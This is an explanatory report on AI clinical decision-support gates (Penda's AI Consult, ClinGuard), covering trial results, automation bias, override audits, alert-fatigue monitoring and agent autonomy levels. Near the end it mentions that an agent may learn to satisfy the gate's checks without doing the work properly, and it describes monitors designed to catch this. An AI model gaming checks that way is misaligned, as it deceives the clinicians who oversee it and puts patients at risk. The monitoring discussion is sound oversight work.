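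It is unclear whether patients felt better as a result. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they had not improved, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. It has since taken part in a randomized trial designed to measure effects on patients.

OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten worked at Penda, which built the tool with its record-system vendor. The raters didn't know who had AI Consult, which protects the comparison from their preferences. But both organizations still had an interest in which results to emphasize, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

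### What a red or green verdict means

Trainers can use the study's results to explain the colors. Korom and colleagues compared the last verdict in each category with the physician raters' judgment. The figures include visits from the comparison group, where the clinician never saw the color.

| Category | Raters found an error: last verdict red | Last verdict yellow | Last verdict green |
|---|---|---|---|
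| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green verdict on treatment, and no treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red. Clinicians therefore could not rely on either color alone to tell whether the treatment was sound. For the choice of tests, the color gave them no useful information.

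These percentages are approximate, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed about treatment errors only modestly more often than chance would predict. The table also covers only final verdicts. Clinicians who fixed an obvious mistake removed that visit from the red column, so a red pop-up may be right more than 68% of the time when it first appears.

The same colors would indicate different odds of an error in a hospital with fewer errors. The study's results imply that raters found treatment errors in about 53% of all visits, or odds of about 1.1 to 1. The odds were 2.1 to 1 among visits whose final color was red and 0.5 to 1 among those whose final color was green. The odds of an error were therefore about 1.9 times the overall odds after a final red, and about 0.45 times after a final green.

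Suppose a hospital has treatment errors in 10% of visits, or odds of 1 to 9. If the tool distinguished good plans from bad ones as well there as at Penda, a red would raise the odds to 1.9 to 9, or a 17% chance of an error. A green would lower the chance to about 5%. Staff trained on Penda's figures would greatly overestimate the chance of an error after a red, so each hospital has to measure its own figures.

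The table also shows why zero is a poor target for the left-in-red rate. Some red warnings are wrong, and a clinician who never leaves one in place may be accepting bad advice or writing notes to satisfy the software. Along with the rate, coaches should look at a few cases from each clinician, including those at the top of the ranking.

### Can training help clinicians resist wrong advice?

Penda taught clinicians to take warnings seriously, but the study did not test whether they also became more likely to follow a wrong one. Most evidence on this comes from experiments with invented cases, and it suggests that lectures alone are not enough to keep clinicians from following wrong warnings.

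A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

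Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. That is an average over six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

A general warning that an AI can make mistakes also seems to help little while people are using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was wrong about one kind of image. On those images, participants who had been warned were wrong 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned and 4% for those who had no AI. The warning did help later, when participants worked alone and those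 who had been warned were wrong on 15% of such images, compared with 24% for those who had not.

Experiencing a failure may teach more than hearing about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analyzed data from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were told that the aid could fail, but only half practiced with an aid that missed two of ten faults. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced misses in practice overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others.

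The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one, 74% of students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed alarms. The participants were small groups of students, not clinicians. Still, the results suggest that training for a gate needs to include examples of both kinds of failure, a green verdict on a bad plan and a red verdict on a good one.

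Clinicians can't be relied on to learn a gate's accuracy from daily work. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients each. An AI labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They also rated it more effective in the first group.

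The physicians treated fewer of the patients labeled less sensitive, so they saw fewer of those patients recover, which may have made the label look right. Similarly, clinicians who change the plan after every red warning never find out which original plans were fine, so the hospital has to check a sample of those plans and tell them what it finds.

It may help to give this information at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training, half saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average from three different AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only ChatGPT's advice, half of which contained planted errors. The traffic light was in effect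 a second gate, so the gain may reflect extra information more than better judgment.

Teaching clinicians simply to distrust AI could also do harm by leading them to ignore good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it, so they apparently did not use some of its good advice.

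Clinicians also need help judging whether an AI changed their minds for the better. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a practice case (*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 2026). Using the AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, but their ratings did not reliably show whether the influence was good or bad. Hayden and colleagues suggest that teachers go through such cases with students afterwards.

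Colleagues can add to the pressure to agree. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians rejected unsafe AI advice more often than safe advice, but comments from colleagues persuaded a minority to follow an unsafe recommendation. Peer champions should therefore present cases where they were right to override the gate as well as cases where it helped them. Nurses and pharmacists who discuss the gate's warnings with doctors need the same training.

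### A curriculum

The outline below draws on Penda's experience and these experiments. It is a suggestion, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **What the gate checks.** Trainers show when each check runs and what produces each color, with real examples. At Penda, a missing set of vital signs is meant to trigger a red warning, while a less complete history may not. Clinicians also practice finishing an entry and reading the verdict before they send the patient on.
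2. **What it cannot see.** The gate knows only what is in the record, and it can miss problems even there. Penda's safety reports include a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy and an overlooked positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Trainers should also list known false alarms. One Penda clinician complained of red warnings about injections for patients who were vomiting too much to keep tablets down.
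3. **How often each color is right.** Staff see a table like the one above, made from the hospital's own cases and divided by category. If a color carries no information in some category, the trainer says so and the hospital considers removing it.
4. **How to override.** Clinicians read the gate's reason, check the fact it depends on, and then change the plan or keep it. They practice recording a reason for keeping it and using the emergency bypass. They also hear what the hospital's policy says about a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong.
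5. **How to report a bad alert.** Reporting should take one click, and staff should hear what changed as a result. Penda's clinicians rated 12.5% of AI Consult's responses with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs-down ratings was about 13% in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% later. Clinicians chose which responses to rate, so these figures can't replace an audit of accuracy.

A lecture can cover much of what the verdicts mean, but clinicians also need to practice on cases where the gate is wrong. A hospital could use 20 cases from its own records: five correct reds, five wrong reds, five correct greens and five greens that missed an error. Clinicians would decide on a plan before seeing the verdict and again afterwards, and a trainer would then discuss every change with them.

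If the gate is wrong in ten of twenty training cases, a clinician who obeys every verdict will score 50%. That total doesn't show that the clinician accepted all ten wrong verdicts, so the trainer should report scores separately for the four kinds of case. Trainers should also explain that they deliberately included many more errors than the live gate makes. Otherwise clinicians may expect half of the live gate's verdicts to be wrong.

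Penda's first month suggests that one session before launch is not enough. Coaches should visit in the first weeks, when clinicians are forming habits and the software is still changing. The hospital should repeat the third part whenever it changes the model, its instructions or the thresholds, because the old accuracy figures may no longer apply.

Pharmacists and others who sign an AI agent's drafts need different training. An "approve" verdict from a gate like ClinGuard means only that the draft met the gate's rules, and the dose may still be wrong for the patient. Their practice set should include approved drafts with clinical errors, and they should work out their own answer before opening the agent's draft. Penda's results come from clinicians whose own plans were under review, so those results can't show how well this training would work for people who review an AI's drafts.

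## Telling a justified override from an ignored warning

A log can show that a clinician dismissed a warning, but a hospital has to review individual cases to learn whether the clinician was right to. Reviewers have often found that most overrides of ordinary medication alerts were justified. When experts reviewed red warnings from Penda's AI Consult in a 2026 trial, they found nearly the reverse.

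### How to run the audit

The steps below combine methods from several studies of medication alerts with some additions. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on an AI gate.

1. Draw a random sample from each type of warning. Include warnings that the log lists as followed.
2. Give the reviewers the patient's record as it stood when the warning appeared, with everything later removed.
3. Have two reviewers decide separately whether the warning pointed to a real problem in this patient. They should do this before they learn what the clinician did.
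4. Show them the clinician's action and any recorded reason, and ask whether the response was reasonable given what the clinician could have known.
5. Bring in a third reviewer when the two disagree, and record how often that happens.
6. Have someone who has not seen these verdicts check whether the patient came to harm.

Each case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Clinician followed the warning | Clinician overrode the warning |
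|---|---|---|
| **Warning was right** | The gate worked | Probably an ignored warning |
| **Warning was wrong** | The clinician obeyed bad advice | Justified override |

The top right cell includes the word "probably" because a clinician can have a good reason to go ahead despite a real problem. For example, a patient may need two drugs that interact. Judging the response separately in step 4 catches such cases.

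Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, carried out a similar audit in a Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged 382 alerts and the doctors' responses to them. They considered 92% of the responses appropriate, largely because doctors had correctly dismissed 340 irrelevant alerts. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant, and doctors responded inappropriately to 15 of those.

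The audit also found a fault in the log, which listed 182 of the 382 alerts as followed. Many doctors had removed the flagged prescription and then reordered it within 48 hours. When the reviewers counted these cases as overrides, the number of overrides rose from 200 to 355, so at least 155 of the "followed" alerts had not changed the treatment.

McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that researchers have mostly judged only overrides. An audit limited to overrides can't find clinicians who obeyed a wrong warning.

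A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the share of overrides that were ignored warnings. If reviewers find five among 100 overrides, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. That range is narrow enough to spot a serious problem with one type of warning, but not to tell whether last month was better than this one.

### Why reviewers should not know what happened to the patient

People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how easy the ending was to foresee (hindsight bias) and to judge the decision by its result (outcome bias). Both biases make an override look worse if the patient later came to harm.

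van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, measured the effect with 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam. Each supervisor graded the reasoning in six written cases. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Half the supervisors read that the patient recovered, and the others read that the patient got worse because of a clot. Everything before the ending was identical.

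Across the six cases, the average grade was 6.26 out of 10 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the ending alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. The supervisors graded each case again after writing feedback, and their grades did not change significantly. Asking reviewers to think harder is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

St Emlyn's *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which clinicians rated the care of a patient with a headache as poor if the patient died and adequate if the patient recovered. Ratings of a chest pain case showed no such difference. Senior clinicians were as prone to hindsight bias as junior ones, so a hospital can't avoid it by choosing experienced reviewers.

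A good outcome can mislead reviewers too. If a clinician clicks past a correct allergy warning and the patient doesn't react, a reviewer who knows the outcome may dismiss the override as harmless. For the same reason, a hospital shouldn't build its audit from incident reports, which mainly cover cases where something visibly went wrong.

### When reviewers disagree

Two careful reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same override. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

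kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97 in their review of medication alert studies. In the Seoul audit, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate.

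Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most cases. Suppose two reviewers each approve 92% of responses. They would agree on about 85% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on roughly 90%. The disagreements matter because they affect the rare cases the audit is looking for. If reviewers wrongly judged 5% of the 340 justified overrides in Seoul to be unjustified, they would add 17 false cases to the 15 real ones.

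Clear written criteria probably help reviewers agree. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports a kappa of 0.85 among experts who judged an AI's advice on newborn care in Kenya, where a national protocol sets out much of what to do. But reviewers who all apply the same poor criterion can agree and still be wrong.

### Which medication overrides were justified

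In the studies that Poly and colleagues covered, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Three of the studies, all involving researchers from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, show how much this share depends on the alert and the setting. The table gives the figures.

| Type of alert | Intensive care, 2016–17 | Teaching hospital, 2009–12 | Outpatients, 2009–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
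| Drug allergy | 83.4% | 96.5% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | Not listed | 98% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 82% | 62% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 87.5% | Not listed | 12% |
| Patient's age | 14.3% | Not listed | 39% |
| Dose | 43.9% | Not listed | Not listed |

Overrides of allergy alerts were usually justified in all three settings, as were overrides of duplicate alerts in the two settings with figures. Outpatient and intensive care had opposite results for kidney alerts, with overrides usually justified in one setting but not the other. The intensive care figure for age alerts is based on few overrides, because clinicians there overrode only 2.3% of those alerts.

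The share of overrides judged appropriate can vary widely, even for the same kind of alert in a similar setting. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as the outpatient column, but its reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in that column. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and the practices had already removed many unimportant alerts. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

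The share of overrides that are appropriate varies just as widely for dose alerts in intensive care. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* summarizes a study in which almost 90% of overrides were appropriate, about twice the share in the table. That study covered only doses above a set maximum, most often of insulin.

Allergy overrides aren't always safe either. In the two Saudi hospitals with more than 4 million alerts, reviewers found that allergy alerts were among those clinicians most often overrode inappropriately, according to the *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. A hospital that switched off its allergy alerts because of the Boston figures could put patients at risk.

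The choice of clinicians to sample also matters. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that 40 of 584 prescribers received almost half of the kidney alerts and overrode 90.5% of them. Almost half of a random sample of those alerts would therefore come from about 7% of the prescribers. Reviewers examined 289 overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate, usually because the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly or was fluctuating.

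These verdicts seem to be related to safety. Five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues also looked for harm from the drugs, and the review lists all five as finding more harm after inappropriate overrides.

### The randomized trial of AI Consult

The 2025 study of AI Consult by Korom and colleagues found fewer errors but could not establish whether patients got better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether they did in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and analyzed 9,347 of the patients.

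The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none.

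The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, possibly because patients in the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If the AI group had more patients at clinics where failures were common, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

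### Why better notes did not clearly lead to better health

Expert reviewers rated the AI group's notes more highly, with 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. Treatment failures did not clearly fall, and there could be several reasons for this.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients would have recovered anyway. A better plan for a cold, for example, makes little difference to the outcome. The trial was also designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but the adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, too small for a trial of this size to confirm. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

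Better notes may also have made the improvement in care look larger than it was. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so reviewers may partly have been grading the AI's writing. The trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, or in how clinicians managed high blood pressure. These results are stronger evidence of better documentation than of better treatment, although Agweyu and colleagues describe the evidence for better care as strong.

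The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in that group had probably just spent months using AI Consult. Anything they had learned from it would narrow the gap between the groups. Also, many clinicians who had the tool did not follow all of its advice.

### What the panel's verdicts can support

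Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. It then judged whether the clinician was justified in following or not following the advice.

| How far the clinician followed the advice | Cases | Decision judged justified |
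|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not at all | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **284 (28.4%)** |

If the panel was right, clinicians ignored much good advice. In the Seoul emergency department, by contrast, 93% of alerts were irrelevant, so dismissing an alert was usually correct.

The 28.4% is uncertain for several reasons. The article describes two independent reviewers for treatment failures but not for red alerts, and it gives no measure of agreement on the red alerts. The panel worked from the record, which may not show that a patient refused a test or couldn't afford it. Its members rated both the AI's advice and the decision, and a confident written recommendation may have made other reasonable plans look wrong.

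The middle row, where clinicians followed the advice only partly, is the hardest to interpret. The published figures don't separate clinicians who changed the drug but skipped a suggested blood test from those who fixed a trivial problem but left a dangerous one uncorrected.

Most decisions the panel rejected probably did no visible harm within two weeks. If a third of visits in the AI group drew a red alert, roughly as in the 2025 study, and the panel's verdicts were typical, clinicians would have made about 1,100 unjustified decisions. The AI group had 102 treatment failures, so at least 90% of those decisions would not have led to one.

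The review is therefore good evidence that AI Consult's red alerts were usually sensible and that clinicians often did not act on part of the advice, but weak evidence about how many patients this put in danger. To find that out, reviewers would have to rate the importance of each piece of advice the clinician did not follow.

### Turning overrides into training data

Singh and colleagues propose using overrides to train the AI itself. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers. An override is a similar choice, because the clinician rejects the AI's recommendation and does something else.

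Suppose an AI recommends starting a heart-failure drug and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The software would save the patient's data, the recommendation, the clinician's action and, later, the patient's outcome. It would label the recommendation and action "referral preferred to drug". If the clinician instead prescribed the drug at a lower dose, the label would be more informative, because it would show that the advice was nearly right and how to improve it.

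From many such pairs, the AI learns a score, R, for each possible action. The model assumes that

chance of preferring the clinician's action = σ(β × (R of clinician's action − R of AI's advice))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The weight β reflects the clinician's skill in that area of medicine, κ, on a scale from 0 to 1:

β = β₀ + β₁ × κ

The skill weight is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which an AI stops giving correct advice because many clinicians lack the skill to act on it. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation for the heart-failure drug because they have never started a patient on it. An AI that gave every clinician equal weight would learn that referral is better.

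A simplified calculation with invented weights shows how the correction works. Suppose the 35 clinicians have a skill of 0.2 and the other 15 a skill of 0.9, with β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 2. Each override then counts 0.9 and each acceptance 2.3. The acceptances total 34.5 and the overrides 31.5, so the drug wins. If β₁ is 1 instead, the totals are 21 and 24.5, and the drug loses. The AI's advice could therefore depend on β₁, for which nobody yet has a tested value.

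### The risk of learning bad habits

The skill weight doesn't protect against fatigue. An excellent cardiologist who clicks past a warning at the end of a long shift still has a high κ, so the AI would treat that click as expert advice. Singh and colleagues suggest updating the skill estimates weekly, which is too slow to detect a drop in performance that lasts an hour. They would discard overrides caused by lack of time, but the software has to infer the cause from patterns in the data.

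Clinicians completely rejected AI Consult's advice in 232 of the reviewed cases, and the panel thought they were wrong to do so in 214 of them. An AI trained on those rejections without the panel's verdicts would tend to stop giving good warnings. Its override rate would then fall, which would look like an improvement.

Singh and colleagues recognize a similar danger. Once an AI stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so their responses can't show that dropping it was a mistake. They also warn that skilled clinicians may share a bad habit, which the skill weight would amplify, and that clinicians may treat some groups of patients differently without a medical reason.

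They offer several safeguards:

- Developers check the trained model against patients' outcomes in cases kept out of training, and reject it if the actions it prefers go with worse results.
- The system occasionally brings back recommendations it has stopped making, so that developers can test them on known cases.
- Developers compare its advice with clinical guidelines and with other sites.
- They look for clinicians who accept nearly everything, and give early responses little weight.

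The outcome check is the most important of these and the hardest to do well. Sicker patients may be more likely both to have their advice overridden and to be hospitalized, which would make the override look harmful even if it helped. Singh and colleagues say that developers need statistical methods designed for this problem, but don't work them out. Their design also lacks a safeguard against unfair treatment of some groups, which they say it needs before wide use.

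None of this has published test results. The idea came from work at a single company, and Singh and colleagues say that validation is under way. Until results appear, a hospital would do better to train the AI only on overrides that reviewers have judged justified, and to require clinicians' approval before it drops any warning.

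## Finding ignored warnings and repairing the gate

An audit shows whether clinicians' overrides were justified at one point in time. A hospital has to measure clinicians' responses repeatedly to notice that they have started to ignore good warnings, and there is no agreed way to do this. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews of alerts for a method. Only one review included a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

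### A proposed measure

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses. The hospital establishes a baseline, then tracks the rate over time, allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. An appropriate response can be an override, so correctly dismissing a useless warning does not count as fatigue.

An override rate alone can lead a hospital to the wrong repair. In one outpatient study, override rates varied widely by alert type, whereas clinicians who were simply tired of alerts would probably override every type at a similar rate. Clinicians overrode drug-interaction alerts inappropriately more often than any other type, though these alerts did not have the highest override rate overall. The clinicians may have underestimated the danger of these interactions, in which case stating the severity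 more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

Ray and colleagues call their measure hypothetical, and nobody has tested it. Most research lacks the data the measure requires. Of the 22 reviews, 12 reported how many alerts fired and 10 reported override rates, but only 3 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

When most warnings are wrong, a clinician can also score well on this measure by dismissing all of them. If only 10 of every 100 warnings point to a real danger, that clinician scores 90%. A hospital should therefore calculate the rate separately for correct warnings, where the same clinician would score zero.

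The baseline is also hard to establish. Nobody sees the warnings in shadow mode, so it has to come from the first weeks of live use, when staff may already be tired of alerts from other software. At Penda, clinicians acted on few of the red warnings from the start, so there was no decline to detect. A low but steady response rate is not fatigue by this definition, but the hospital still has to fix it.

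### What to put on the dashboard

No single measure can show whether a gate is working, because each can look good even when the gate is failing. The measures below are a suggested minimum.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Warnings per clinician per shift | A few people may receive most of them |
| Warnings per 100 actions checked | The rate stays flat if both actions and warnings double |
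| Positive predictive value | Harmful actions that the gate never flagged |
| Appropriate response rate, separately for correct and wrong warnings | Mistakes by the reviewers who judge the responses |
| Median time to response | Warnings that nobody answered, which have no response time |
| Share of escalations unanswered at the deadline | Cases that someone closed unread just in time |
| Harm after overrides | Harm to patients whose clinicians obeyed a wrong warning |

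Raising the threshold can improve the positive predictive value while letting more harmful actions pass, so the hospital should keep checking a sample of passed actions after launch, as it did in shadow mode.

The hospital should also break down every measure by role and shift. If day staff respond appropriately to 90% of 900 correct warnings and night staff to 50% of 100, the overall rate is 86%, which looks acceptable even though night staff mishandle half of their correct warnings. Rates based on few warnings fluctuate, so a team with ten correct warnings a month may need three months of data before anyone draws a conclusion.

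Xie and colleagues recommend measuring nurses' time, mental effort, software alerts and monitor alarms separately. A nurse may receive few warnings from the gate but spend much of the shift answering alarms, and a count of the gate's warnings would miss that load.

*Validation is not enough* compares how soon hospitals learn whether deployed AI systems were right. For Epic's sepsis model, a confirmed diagnosis typically takes days to weeks because it depends on billing codes or a chart review. Without waiting for a diagnosis, a hospital can check daily how many alerts there were, whether anyone acknowledged them and how long staff took to act. It can then use the slower chart reviews to find out what a change in these figures means.

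Research gives little guidance on the level at which a measure should trigger action. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources and found one guideline, which gave only limited advice on measures and statistics. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. A 2026 review of reviews, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, still leaves to future studies the questions of which measures should trigger action and how to measure alert fatigue. Until those questions are answered, each hospital has to choose its own limits and record its reasons.

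### Telling a lasting decline from a bad week

If a hospital reacts to every poor week, it will spend much of its time investigating chance. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up shortfalls from one week to the next:

new total = previous total + (baseline − this week's rate) − allowance

The allowance keeps small dips from adding to the total. A negative total resets to zero, so good weeks don't hide a later fall. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit.

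In the invented example below, clinicians at first respond appropriately to 80% of correct warnings. The allowance is 5 points and the limit is 20.

| Week | Unit A: rate | Unit A: total | Unit B: rate | Unit B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0 | 79% | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 13 | 72% | 3 |
| 3 | 81% | 7 | 70% | 8 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 71% | 12 |
| 5 | 78% | 0 | 69% | 18 |
| 6 | 82% | 0 | 70% | 23 (alarm) |

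Unit A has one very bad week and recovers without setting off the alarm. Unit B never has a week that bad, but its rate stays about 10 points below the baseline and sets off the alarm in week 6. An alarm for any week below 65% would have gone off for unit A and missed unit B.

The method needs enough correct warnings each week to keep false alarms rare. If each weekly rate comes from 50 correct warnings, chance alone would set off this alarm roughly once in 20 years. With 20 a week, that rises to about once every 16 months. Reviewers can't tell which warnings are correct until they check them, so finding 50 takes about 116 reviews when 43% of warnings are correct and 500 when 10% are. A small hospital could use monthly totals, but it would notice a decline later.

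The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Unit B's clinicians may be tired, the unit may have new staff, or the software may have started showing warnings too late in the visit. Someone has to look at cases and talk to the clinicians before deciding what to change.

### ClinGuard's automatic alarms

Wu and colleagues would build this kind of monitoring into ClinGuard. While the gate runs in shadow mode, the software records the gate's normal pattern of verdicts on each hospital unit. In live use, it checks for lasting departures from that pattern using a cumulative sum over a rolling window, seven days by default. It also tracks override rates, the time staff take to acknowledge a case, and the share of escalations that prove unnecessary.

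One of the alarms concerns how evenly the gate's verdicts are spread. Wu and colleagues measure this with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of proposals that received each verdict, and Σ means the sum over all four verdicts. If the gate approves 70% of proposals, revises 15%, escalates 10% and vetoes 5%, H is about 0.91 with natural logarithms. If it approves everything, H is zero. An alarm goes off when H moves far from the unit's baseline in either direction.

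Entropy can miss a large change, because it doesn't depend on which verdict has which share. If approvals fell to 10% and escalations rose to 70%, H would still be 0.91, even though reviewers would have seven times as many escalations. The dashboard should therefore show the four shares as well.

A separate alarm goes off when the gate approves 100% of proposals and nobody has recently changed its rules. An agent that has learned the local rules well should get nearly everything approved, but it may also have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly. On a quiet unit, this alarm could often go off by chance. If 2% of proposals should be rejected and the unit produces 30 proposals a week, more than half of weeks will have none that should be rejected.

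This alarm covers only the gate's verdicts, not reviewers' sign-offs. A hospital could apply the same idea to its reviewers. Someone who has approved 500 drafts in a row may have stopped reading them, or the drafts may all have been good, so the sensible next step is to check a sample of that person's cases.

ClinGuard's ceiling on override rates also acts as an alarm, since exceeding it starts the process for testing a looser threshold. Without the clinicians' review in that process, the gate could drop good warnings just because people often override them. Training an AI on unreviewed overrides carries a similar risk.

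When the monitoring detects a problem, the software can reduce what the AI agent may do alone. ClinGuard has three levels of autonomy:

- At level 0, the agent drafts actions in shadow mode and nothing happens.
- At level 1, a person approves each action.
- At level 2, the agent can complete defined, low-risk administrative jobs without approval.

A failed delivery, an overdue task or a cluster of vetoes can lower the level within seconds, at least by design. Slower signals, such as a rising override rate or worse results for one group of patients, can lower it after the software has analyzed a full window of data.

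Moving proposals down a level suits a faulty agent but could make alert fatigue worse. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 1,000 daily proposals run at level 2. If the hospital moves them to level 1 because it sees signs of alert fatigue, reviewers get 500 more drafts to sign each day, which is more than eight hours of work even at one minute each. When reviewer fatigue is the problem, the hospital should pause some of the agent's work or add staff instead.

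ClinGuard sets a new baseline whenever the hospital changes the AI model, the rules or the workflow. That makes sense for the gate's verdicts, but frequent updates could hide a slow decline, because each new baseline would be set at a slightly worse level. The hospital should keep the original figures and compare new results with those as well.

None of these alarms has run in live care. Wu and colleagues have calculated the monitoring measures only on past examples. The gate approved no proposals in their bench tests, so they could not test the alarm for 100% approval.

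### Planting test cases for reviewers

The pilot suggested for setting the threshold mixes known errors into the drafts that reviewers check. A hospital could continue this after launch to measure reviewers' attention directly. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. No one seems to have published a trial of this method with people who review an AI's clinical proposals. ClinGuard uses known errors to test its rules, but not its reviewers.

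The method would solve the shortage of correct warnings, because the hospital already knows the right answer to each planted case. It still needs many cases. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. A team given one planted case a day would need over three months to reach 100, and would spend about eight hours on them at five minutes each. A team can manage that workload, but this pace is too slow to judge individuals.

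The ethical objections are serious because a planted overdose could reach a real patient if a reviewer approves it and the software carries out the order. The test cases should therefore exist only on the review screen, with no connection to the system that places orders. Copies of old cases with the names changed are safer than false entries in a current patient's record, because a nurse might act on a false entry.

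Planted cases also take time from waiting patients. A hospital could stop planting cases when the queue is long, but it would learn nothing about how well people review under pressure, which is what it most needs to know. As a compromise, it could plant a few during busy periods and never place one ahead of an urgent case.

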